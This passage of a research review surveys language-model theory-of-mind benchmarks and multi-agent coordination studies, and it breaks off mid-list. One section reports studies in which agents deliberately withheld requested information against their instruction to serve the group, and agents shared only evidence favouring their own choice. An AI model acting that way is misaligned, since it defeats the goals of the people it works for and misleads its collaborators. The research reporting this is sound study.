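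These models may still be able to represent a belief about a belief, despite their low scores at second order. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), one character has a false belief about a color, another knows the truth, and the model must say what the second thinks the first believes. Frontier models were right every time. Instruction-tuned models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters failed, as did all the base models (those without instruction tuning), the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Those items offer only two colors to choose between, whereas a HopToM story contains at least five events that matter, and the difficulty seems to be finding the right one.

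Models do better on the narrative half of HopToM when they reason more. Chain-of-thought prompting brought the average to 39.3 percent at fourth order and 34.8 percent at fifth, and turning on the models' built-in extended reasoning brought it to 60.5 and 57.9 percent. Reasoning models therefore track deep chains of belief much better than the table suggests, but they still get about two in five questions wrong.

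Earlier results suggested the opposite. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that the accuracy of OpenAI's older o3 model on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8 to 69.3 percent as they raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. They concluded that long deliberation makes models less accurate on such questions. But they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. Wrong answers from another older model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of those responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

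The format of the question also matters. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0 to 92.4 percent on the narrative questions and controls, while GPT-6 Sol gained only 2.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6.2. They suggest that options provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. Yet the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter prefixes of the chain, which a model that was not following the chain should have been likely to choose. Claude's open-ended score probably understates its ability, though its multiple-choice score may overstate it. Gong and colleagues found the opposite effect in DeepSeek-R1, which improved from 54.9 to 69.1 percent on Hi-ToM when they removed the options. With options, it tended to try to justify one of them instead of working through the story.

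The control questions show how much shortcuts can help. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, two smaller open-weight models, answered 64 and 56 percent of questions correctly when a simpler question had the same answer, but 10 percent when none did. These figures cover second-order questions and above, all with full effective order. GPT-6 Sol also did better on the fourth-order controls than on the fourth-order questions that need every layer, but the other three frontier models did badly on both.

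People also struggled when twenty adults read three of the stories and answered all 27 questions. At fourth order, they got 41.7 percent of the controls right but only 6.7 percent of the questions with full effective order. They could not reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the full text, so these figures measure memory as well as reasoning and do not show that the models are better. The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.1 when they were right, and less than half of their high-confidence answers were right.

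### The right answer to a shorter question

Many of the models' wrong answers are correct answers to a shorter version of the question, with one or more people dropped from the end of the chain. Asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a model might answer "the oven", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is. On fourth-order questions, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 percent of Qwen3's were of this kind.

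Such a match could be a coincidence, so You and colleagues tested what the answers depended on. They blocked the model's attention to one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely the original answer became. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the full question lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settled only a shorter prefix of the question had almost no effect.

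The pattern reversed for wrong answers that matched a shorter prefix. Hiding the paragraph behind the shorter prefix had the largest effect in 81 percent of Gemma's cases and 90 percent of Qwen3's, while hiding the paragraph the model should have used changed almost nothing. The models had used real evidence, but it answered a different question from the one asked. You et al. ran this experiment only on these two models, with extended reasoning off, so it does not show how a frontier model goes wrong after long deliberation.

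A reviewer who checks only whether the text supports the answer can easily miss this kind of error. "The oven" is a place in the story, a specific passage supports it, and it is what Carol believes.

The same mistake could mislead an agent at work. Suppose Cath wants to predict whether Anne will warn Bill that payments are failing. Anne won't warn him if she thinks he already knows. If Cath mistakes what Anne believes about payments for what Anne thinks Bill believes, she will expect Anne to stay silent even when Anne thinks Bill doesn't know. Cath may then send Bill a second warning, which does little harm, or change her own plans because she assumes Bill hasn't heard, which could do more harm.

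### Writing down who saw what

You and colleagues' own method, HopTrace, divides the work between a language model and a short program. The model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, stating where the object went, whose own belief changed, and who knew that whom was watching. For the story in which Dan looks through the window, the records would be:

1. **Fridge:** Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan, together
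2. **Oven:** Amy, Ben and Carol, together
3. **Cupboard:** Amy and Ben, together
4. **Box:** Dan → Amy

"Together" means that everyone listed saw the event, and this is common knowledge among them. The arrow means that Dan saw Amy with the cake but she did not know he was there. Record 4 therefore supports "Dan thinks Amy thinks the cake is in the box" but not "Amy thinks Dan thinks the cake is in the box".

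The program then takes each prefix of the question in turn and searches the records from the latest to the earliest, stopping at the first one that supports it:

1. For Amy alone, it stops at record 4, since her own belief changed there.
2. For Amy and Ben, it passes over record 4, which does not include Ben, and stops at record 3.
3. For Amy, Ben and Carol, it stops at record 2.
4. For the full chain, it passes over record 4 because Amy did not know that Dan was watching, and over records 3 and 2 because Dan had left. It stops at record 1 and answers "the fridge".

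The program starts every search from the latest record. If it looked up what Dan himself last saw, it would answer "the box". It prints the record it used for each prefix along with the answer.

You et al. compared HopTrace with chain-of-thought prompting, RecToM and TimeToM, which builds a timeline of each character's beliefs. The table gives average percentage accuracy for the four frontier models on the 500 narrative questions with full effective order.

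| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

RecToM had perfect accuracy on Hi-ToM with two models, but here it gets fewer than half of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right. HopTrace has no advantage at second order, but its accuracy does not keep falling as the chain gets longer. It also raised the models' accuracy when they used extended reasoning, from 60.5 to 83.2 percent at fourth order and from 57.9 to 85.8 percent at fifth.

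HopTrace uses few tokens because it reads each story only once. It used an average of 4,235 tokens to answer all nine questions about a story, whereas RecToM used 164,641 to answer five. Each further question needs at most one pass through the records for each name in the chain. The number of possible chains grows quickly with the size of the group, but the program looks up only the chains it is asked about.

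To see which parts of the method mattered, You and colleagues removed them one at a time:

- When the records listed only who saw each event, and not who knew about whom, accuracy fell by 23.5 points.
- When the program stepped back through each character's own beliefs instead of searching separately for each prefix, accuracy fell by 39.9 points.
- When a language model carried out the search in place of the program, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29.2 and 34.4 percent.

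Replacing the model's records with correct ones raised accuracy on a subset of 90 questions from 73.1 to 100 percent, so the remaining errors on those questions came from the records. The perfect score is less impressive because the program applies the same rule that You and colleagues used to design the questions. Qwen3's records often left out who was secretly watching whom, and HopTrace raised its accuracy on the whole test only from 25.3 to 38.7 percent. Hi-ToM is a more independent check because other researchers wrote it, although few of its questions need many layers of belief. HopTrace averaged 84.9 percent on Hi-ToM, compared with 73.3 percent for chain-of-thought prompting.

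These results suggest that keeping an explicit record works better than having a model simulate one mind inside another. Most of the gain comes from moving the nested reasoning into a program that reliably keeps track of the levels. The language model's remaining task is closer to note-taking, and about half of the records that Gemma and Qwen3 wrote drew on a single paragraph of the story.

The method is harder to apply to agents that are part of the story. The model that writes the records has read the whole text, including the part where Dan looks through the window. If Amy kept the records, she would have no entry for Dan. A group of agents could pool what they know to get closer to the narrator's position, by logging every message, who received it, and who knew they had received it. The log would still be missing any private exchanges that nobody recorded.

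A faulty record also produces a wrong answer without warning, because the program treats its records as complete. A reviewer can check the list of records behind each answer, and an entry that misstates who was present is easier to spot than a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. If the model failed to write an entry, however, the reviewer would have to go back to the original messages to discover the omission.

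## Does deeper modeling of a partner improve coordination?

An agent that tracks its partner's beliefs correctly still has to choose an action, while the partner may be trying to predict that choice. Two people who meet in a narrow doorway have this problem. If both step to the same side, they still block each other. If each then waits for the other to move, neither gets through.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define agents by how many layers of reasoning they apply to a partner, much like the levels in an interactive POMDP. An order-0 agent does not model its partner and picks the action that looks best in the current situation. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and picks the action that goes best with that prediction, an order-2 agent does the same for an order-1 partner, and so on. For any k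 above zero:

π_k(s) = the action a that maximizes Q(s, a, π_(k−1)(s))

Here s is the situation, Q(s, a, b) is the expected shared reward if the agent does a and its partner does b, and π_(k−1)(s) is the action the agent predicts its partner will take, worked out from the partner's position. As in an interactive POMDP, two agents of equal order each underestimate the other's order.

### A game in which the agents must differ

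Suppose Anne and Bill repeatedly choose between options A and B. They each get 5 points if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Each remembers only what the other did in the last round, and both have just chosen A.

Each extra layer of modeling reverses Anne's choice. At order 0, she treats Bill's choice of A as fixed, so she switches to B. At order 1, she expects an order-0 Bill to switch to B, so she stays with A. At order 2, she expects an order-1 Bill to stay with A, so she switches to B.

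Two order-0 agents therefore both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never score. Two order-1 agents both stay on A, each waiting for the other to move. Giving both agents another layer reverses both choices, so they still match. The argument holds at any depth, because two agents that do the same calculation in the same situation, and break ties the same way, get the same result.

An order-0 Anne and an order-1 Bill succeed immediately. She switches to B, he stays with A as he planned, and both then have reason to repeat their choices. In this game, any even-order agent succeeds with any odd-order agent.

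Mu and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They ran each pair 30 times, with 15 rounds per run, so the highest possible score was 75. They also gave the agents three harder tasks. In two grid worlds, the agents had to get past each other to reach their goals, and in the cooking game Overcooked, they had to make and deliver a soup in a small symmetric kitchen. The table averages over which agent took which position and counts a failed run as the maximum number of steps.

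| Orders of the two agents | Points, one-round memory | Points, full memory | Grid 1, steps (max. 30) | Grid 2, steps (max. 30) | Overcooked, steps (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
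| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

With full memory, the agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option, and some mismatched pairs scored by accident. After the two agents had alternated in step for a while, each partner's two counts were nearly equal, and randomness in the model's output occasionally led the agents to choose different options.

Even among the pairs that worked, deeper modeling brought no benefit. The shallowest pair, in which one agent modeled its partner and the other didn't, finished the soup slightly sooner than the pair of orders 1 and 2.

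Matching orders matters less when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option, so that two of the three options would succeed whatever the partner chose, and made the model's output more random. Two order-1 agents averaged 54 points, while an order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent averaged between 47 and 61, depending on which played first. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

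### Learning the partner's order

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to learn it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent runs three simulated partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, as experts that each predict the real partner's next move. After each move, it checks which predictions were correct.

They tried two ways of using this record. Under Follow-the-Leader, the agent trusts the expert with the fewest errors so far. Under Hedge, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks to about 37 percent of its previous value after each error. For example, if the experts for orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong once and the expert for order 1 has always been right, the agent trusts the order-1 expert 58 percent of the time.

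Both versions did almost as well with partners of fixed order as an agent that had the right order from the start. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 against orders 0 and 2 and 70 against order 1. We would expect these scores if it began by assuming order 0 and lost one round when that assumption was wrong. Hedge averaged between 70 and 73.

When the adaptive agent played against its own copy, Follow-the-Leader scored 0 in every run because both copies saw the same history, counted the same errors, reached the same estimate and made the same choice. Better estimates of each other could not have helped, because the copies needed something to make them differ. Hedge averaged 68 points with one-round memory because its random draws eventually led the two copies to choose differently.

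### Copies of one model

Many multi-agent systems run several copies of one model, so their agents are likely to reason alike. This can make it harder for them to coordinate, and driverless cars can have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who go ahead, but when both cars yield, neither gets through.

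In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, get stuck in this way. Two agents succeeded if they took all eight targets, such as balls on a table, within ten steps and without communicating. In the first setting, an agent could take a target only if the other agent did not choose it in the same step. In the second, both had to choose the same target. The third mixed the two rules.

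| How the agents chose | Split the targets | Choose the same target | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without modeling the partner | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| By predicting the partner's choice | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| By the Theory of Scene method | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting a partner's move hurt the agents when both had to choose the same target, even though over 90 percent of the predictions were right. Agents that made no predictions already did well at this task. Prediction helped when the agents had to split up, although only about 30 percent of the predictions were right, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not make them more accurate.

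Under Theory of Scene, an agent chooses its part of the work without predicting its partner. It works out from the task whether the targets have to be split or shared, derives a division that any agent could derive from the same scene, and takes the part that goes with its public label, "Leader" or "Follower". This is a convention, a rule that works because everyone follows it, though another rule might have worked equally well.

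The method depends on labels that distinguish the two agents. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents identical descriptions and turned off random sampling, the agents split the targets in 0.7 percent of runs. They did so in 92.7 percent of runs when labeled "A0" and "A1", and in every run when labeled "Leader" and "Follower".

Random sampling is a poor substitute for labels. Two agents that draw from the same probability distribution over eight targets will pick the same target at least one time in eight. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they have to pick different targets with eight, six, four and two left, so their chance is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 percent. When Yuan and colleagues turned on random sampling, agents without labels succeeded in only 11 to 13 percent of runs, even with ten steps available.

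Yuan and colleagues also gave the predicting agents the same instructions for reading the task and the label, but still had them act on their predictions. Success at splitting the targets rose to 88.7 percent, while success at choosing the same target fell to 68.7 percent. Each agent had the rule it needed but departed from it because of a guess about its partner.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing with a copy of themselves, and had them play single rounds of various games without communicating. The baseline was the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players follow the same strategy and neither gains by changing it alone. Most models beat this baseline when the players had to make matching choices, but several open-weight models scored close to the worst possible outcome when the choices had to differ. The two frontier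 models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly all the games. The copies were labeled Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those labels to tell themselves apart.

### The dining philosophers

Programmers have long had to deal with symmetric agents that block one another. In Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

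Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, had language models play the philosophers for up to 30 steps, with everyone acting simultaneously and no communication.

| Agent | Runs | Runs with a deadlock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% |
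| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% |

Random moves led to the fewest deadlocks because philosophers who move at random rarely all reach the same way at once. The samples are too small to rank most of the five models, and all five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and either changed its instructions or let the agents exchange messages. The default and the single message round had 30 runs each, and every other row below had 20.

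| Change | What it adds | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Predict what the neighbors will do | Modeling, with advice to wait | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Sometimes wait before grabbing | Convention | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | Convention | 0% | 0.733 |
| One round of messages | Communication | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | Communication | 0% | 0.557 |
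| Five rounds of messages | Communication | 5.0% | 0.532 |

Under the fixed rule, even-numbered philosophers picked up their right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore reach first for the fork between them. Whoever misses it waits with empty hands, so the philosophers can never all hold one fork each. No philosopher has to predict anything. Of the methods in the table, the rule produced the most meals but shared them least evenly, because the program always gave a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher.

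The apparently strong result for modeling may not come from prediction alone, because the prompt also told agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. In the next row, telling agents to wait sometimes was enough to prevent deadlock. Agents with the prediction prompt ate about twice as many meals as those told only to wait sometimes, so predicting their neighbors may have helped them choose when to wait. A cleaner test would ask for predictions without advising agents to wait. The difference between 5 percent and 0 percent is one deadlock in 20 runs, which could easily be chance.

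Messages in DPBench always arrive, so the agents playing the philosophers are better off than the generals, whose messengers might be captured. They still need time to settle on different plans. In a single round, they all announce their intentions without knowing the others' current plans, so the announcements may clash. Three rounds let them revise their announcements, but took four to five times as many model calls. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76 percent of the time. Giving agents a memory of the last three or five steps, without messages, had no detectable effect.

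### Partners from another developer

Someone has to set up conventions and labels. Agents from different developers may meet without a common rule or a communication channel, and the main argument for modeling a partner is that it needs neither. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

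If Alice and Bob had agreed on what the light meant, they would score 10 every time. Without an agreement, "on" could equally mean cat or dog, so guessing scores 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Alice models Bob well, she should realize that she can't know how he will read the light, and remove the wall.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but chose "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Neither had any sign of the mismatch before Bob guessed.

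Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. This should have helped any model that consistently treated the same convention as the natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of games before it was told about the copy, and in about 5 percent afterward. In the remaining games, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

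More reasoning did not reliably help either. Higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention. Models that wrote a program to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog. That order reverses if the other agent reads the rules in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

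A short written principle did help. It told agents to avoid actions that rest on an arbitrary convention, and developers could agree on it without knowing the game. Agents given this principle consistently removed the wall. It reduced failures in six of nine test games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious when they played the same kind of game ten times in a row. They kept accepting a lower payoff for the safe option instead of working out a convention as they went.

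### Where modeling helped

Modeling a partner helps more when the agent can learn something from the partner's behavior. In Yuan and colleagues' version of Overcooked, agents that did not predict their partner delivered 2.4 dishes per game, agents that did delivered 3.1, and agents using Theory of Scene delivered 3.7.

Prediction also becomes more useful when the partner differs from the agent. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one of the two Qwen agents with Gemma-4-26B, the predicting agents' average success across the three target-taking settings rose from 71 to 84 percent. With Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker partner, the average was 66 percent. In Mu and colleagues' Overcooked kitchen, the adaptive agent also worked with partners that were not language models. Across a mix of partners, it took an average of 48 steps with Follow-the-Leader, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order and 49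 for an older kind of agent trained by reinforcement learning.

Language models can also infer what a partner means by a hint. Hayler and colleagues found that models matched human scores in a hinting game by using the same kinds of inference as people, such as inferring why the partner chose one hint over another. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) reports that models that were better at interpreting a partner's hint also scored higher in the card game Hanabi, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.58 for predicting how the partner would interpret a hint, which takes one more layer of modeling. These correlations do not show that modeling a partner caused the higher scores, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both modeling its partner and playing Hanabi.

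### Larger teams

These gains come mostly from pairs. When every agent has to choose the same target, small prediction errors compound. If each agent picks the right target 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, two agents succeed in 81 percent of attempts and five in 59 percent. Yuan and colleagues found that as the team grew from two to five agents, every method they tested except their own became less reliable at such tasks.

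A further experiment tested groups of up to 100 agents that harvest from a shared resource, which collapses if they take too much. In the group of 100, an agent that keeps hypotheses about the others' strategies still tried to predict 92 of the 99 others, and 48 percent of its decisions were lost because the response was too long or unreadable. A simpler predicting agent tried to predict only 26 of the others and lost 37 percent of its decisions. When a decision was lost, the agent made a default move, which the others could not tell apart from a deliberate one.

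Theory of Scene agents calculate a fair share from the size of the group, so their reasoning does not get longer as the group grows. They sustained the resource much longer than the predicting agents, but some runs still collapsed early. In those runs, the agents usually divided the sustainable half of the resource correctly until one round in which they mistakenly divided all of it.

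## Do language-model agents share what only they know?

The Theory of Scene agents could use a rule to divide the targets because they all saw the same scene. When each agent holds different facts, the group has to share them before any rule can lead to the right answer. Resolution, the operator logicians use for pooling knowledge, is defined so that this sharing is complete. Language-model agents have to choose what to say, and they may leave out a fact the group needs.

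### Hidden profiles

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to study this problem in people. A group has to choose among several options. Every member gets a set of shared facts that favor a wrong option, plus some facts that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts.

Human groups often fail to share what only one member knows. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people mention shared facts more often than private ones, and they favor facts that support the option they already prefer. Shared facts would come up more often even without any bias, because more people can mention them. If each of four members has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a private fact comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact all four know comes up 76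 percent of the time.

Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the design for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). In one of their tasks, four agents play village leaders who must decide where to evacuate.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | A bridge over the river leads to West City |
| All four | A tunnel leads to East Town |
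| All four | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| All four | Hotels in West City are ready with supplies |
| All four | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy |
| All four | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
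| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But Agents 1 and 2 could work out together that the river is about to flood the bridge, and Agents 3 and 4 could work out that the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway.

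The private facts work in pairs, like the two bits in the XOR example. Agent 1 knows that the river is below the bridge, which on its own sounds like a reason to use the bridge. It has little reason to mention the river's height as a danger unless it considers that another agent may know something that changes what the height means. It also cannot tell which of its eight facts is private, because Li and colleagues list the facts in random order and do not tell the agents that their information differs.

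### Thirty percent together, eighty percent alone

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when each had only its own. High scores with full information are therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected, at least for GPT-4.1.

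Across 15 models, agents that each held only some of the facts chose the right option 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1 percent after discussion and 98.1 percent with full information. The gap was widest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, at 75 percentage points, and discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

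Li and colleagues also gave their three hand-written tasks to people, in groups of four with 15 minutes to chat.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 10.8 percent after 5 rounds, 20.0 percent after 10, 23.3 percent after 15 and 13.3 percent after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds reinforced a wrong consensus. The final drop may also be due to chance, since the margins of error range from 3 to 10 points.

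### Where the facts get lost

A group can fail because its members do not share their facts or because they cannot combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarizing each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
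| Two-stage exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure of every fact in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure almost eliminated the failures, so both models can combine the facts once they have them. The summaries helped Gemini far more than GPT-4.1. Since the summaries could only repeat what agents had already said, this suggests that Gemini agents had disclosed many of the right facts and then overlooked them.

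The improvement may be smaller on other tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 percent in free discussion on the whole benchmark, so these 18 tasks seem unusually hard for it.

In the two-stage exchange, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts per round and giving a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. In the evacuation task, an agent that picked four of its eight facts at random would include the private one half the time, and all four agents would do so one time in 16. A score of 80 percent suggests that agents choose much better than chance when they have to keep adding facts and look for objections.

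Asking agents to disclose what they knew was less effective than making them do so. GPT-4.1 had scored 23.3 percent on the three hand-written tasks. Telling agents that their information differed raised the score to 36.7 percent. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent, which closed about half of the gap to the full-information score of 73.3 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which come from 18 different tasks.

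The standard prompt may have caused part of the problem. It limited each message to one or two sentences, so an agent with eight facts to share had to spread them over several turns. In a long discussion, the agent can share them all, but only if it keeps adding facts after the others have started to agree.

### Do agents overlook what others don't know?

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others may know but have not said. In their transcripts, agents using better models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more, while those using weaker models quickly agreed on a popular option.

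If this explanation is right, free discussion requires agents to model each other, but only very shallowly. Agent 1 only has to consider that the others may not know how high the river is, and that one of them may know something else about it. It does not have to follow a chain of beliefs through several agents. A rule that every agent posts everything it knows removes even the need for this shallow modeling.

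Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested the idea more directly by running all 65 tasks with and without an instruction to consider what the other agents might know, lack or believe. The instruction raised accuracy from 67.4 to 75.3 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 71.5 to 79.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

This supports the explanation, but the instruction also included advice to ask targeted questions and share evidence that others might lack. That advice may have produced some or all of the gain, much as the advice to wait may have helped the dining philosophers. Ruan and colleagues did not test the advice without the modeling.

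Their results also show that 30 percent is no longer typical. Both models scored more than twice that without the added instruction, although differences in setup may explain some of the increase.

Other evidence suggests that overlooking what information others lack is at most part of the problem. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed helped by 13 points, but it should have helped more if this were the whole problem. Some agents also withhold information when they know exactly who needs it.

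Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a task in which nobody has to guess. Ten agents start with different parts of a pool of 100 pieces of information and need sets of four pieces to complete their jobs. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send pieces at no cost, senders keep their own copies, and every agent has instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. Agents that ask for what they need and answer every request complete about 204 jobs in 20 rounds.

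Yadav and colleagues then automated either the requests or the replies. An agent mainly has to answer requests when those are automatic, and when replies are automatic it only has to ask for the right pieces and submit finished jobs. The table gives the percentage of the 204 jobs that were completed.

| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
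| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |

The first three models, all from OpenAI, did nearly perfectly when they did not have to answer requests, but very badly when answering was their main job. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these agents chose to withhold information. The researchers found explicit decisions to withhold it in the private notes that agents wrote before acting, though such notes may be rationalizations of a choice rather than its cause.

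The conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. With nothing automated, it answered about 95 percent of requests truthfully, but its output fell by two-thirds when requests became automatic. The automatic system asks every holder of every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled with the volume.

Models that withheld information did better when they received a small payment for each truthful reply. Models that had trouble carrying out the task roughly doubled their output when they were explicitly told to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once. Neither remedy requires an agent to think harder about what its partners know.

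### Sharing only one side

Agents can also mislead one another while sharing only true facts. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. Each finding is positive and counts equally, so the candidate with more findings is the better one. Each agent sees which of its notes are private and can post one of them in each of three rounds.

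In the hardest version, the shared briefing has three findings that favor the weaker candidate and one that favors the stronger. Each agent also privately holds one additional finding that favors the weaker candidate and two that favor the stronger.

| Findings that an agent can see | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4 | 3 |
| After everyone posts all three notes | 8 | 11 |
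| After everyone posts only the note that supports its current choice | 8 | 3 |

Three rounds are just enough for every agent to post everything it knows. But if agents post only what supports their current choice, they all become more confident in the wrong candidate, and none has a reason to object because every posted finding is true.

Mansuri and colleagues found this kind of selective sharing in models that reason before answering. Those models used the evidence on the board better than GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that does not reason first, but they less often disclosed enough to settle the question. GPT-4o-mini therefore gained more from discussion. When Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, the gain from discussion rose in all six models they compared.

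In this task, agents know that the others have not seen their private notes. Their mistake is to argue for an answer when the group needs evidence on both sides. Considering what the others have not seen would not correct this, because an agent can always find a private note that supports its answer.

### When a wrong majority holds

Selective sharing is especially harmful when a group has already settled on a wrong answer. Mansuri and colleagues model such premature consensus with three rates:

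- **c**, the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- **a**, the chance that an agent who does so also adopts that answer in private.
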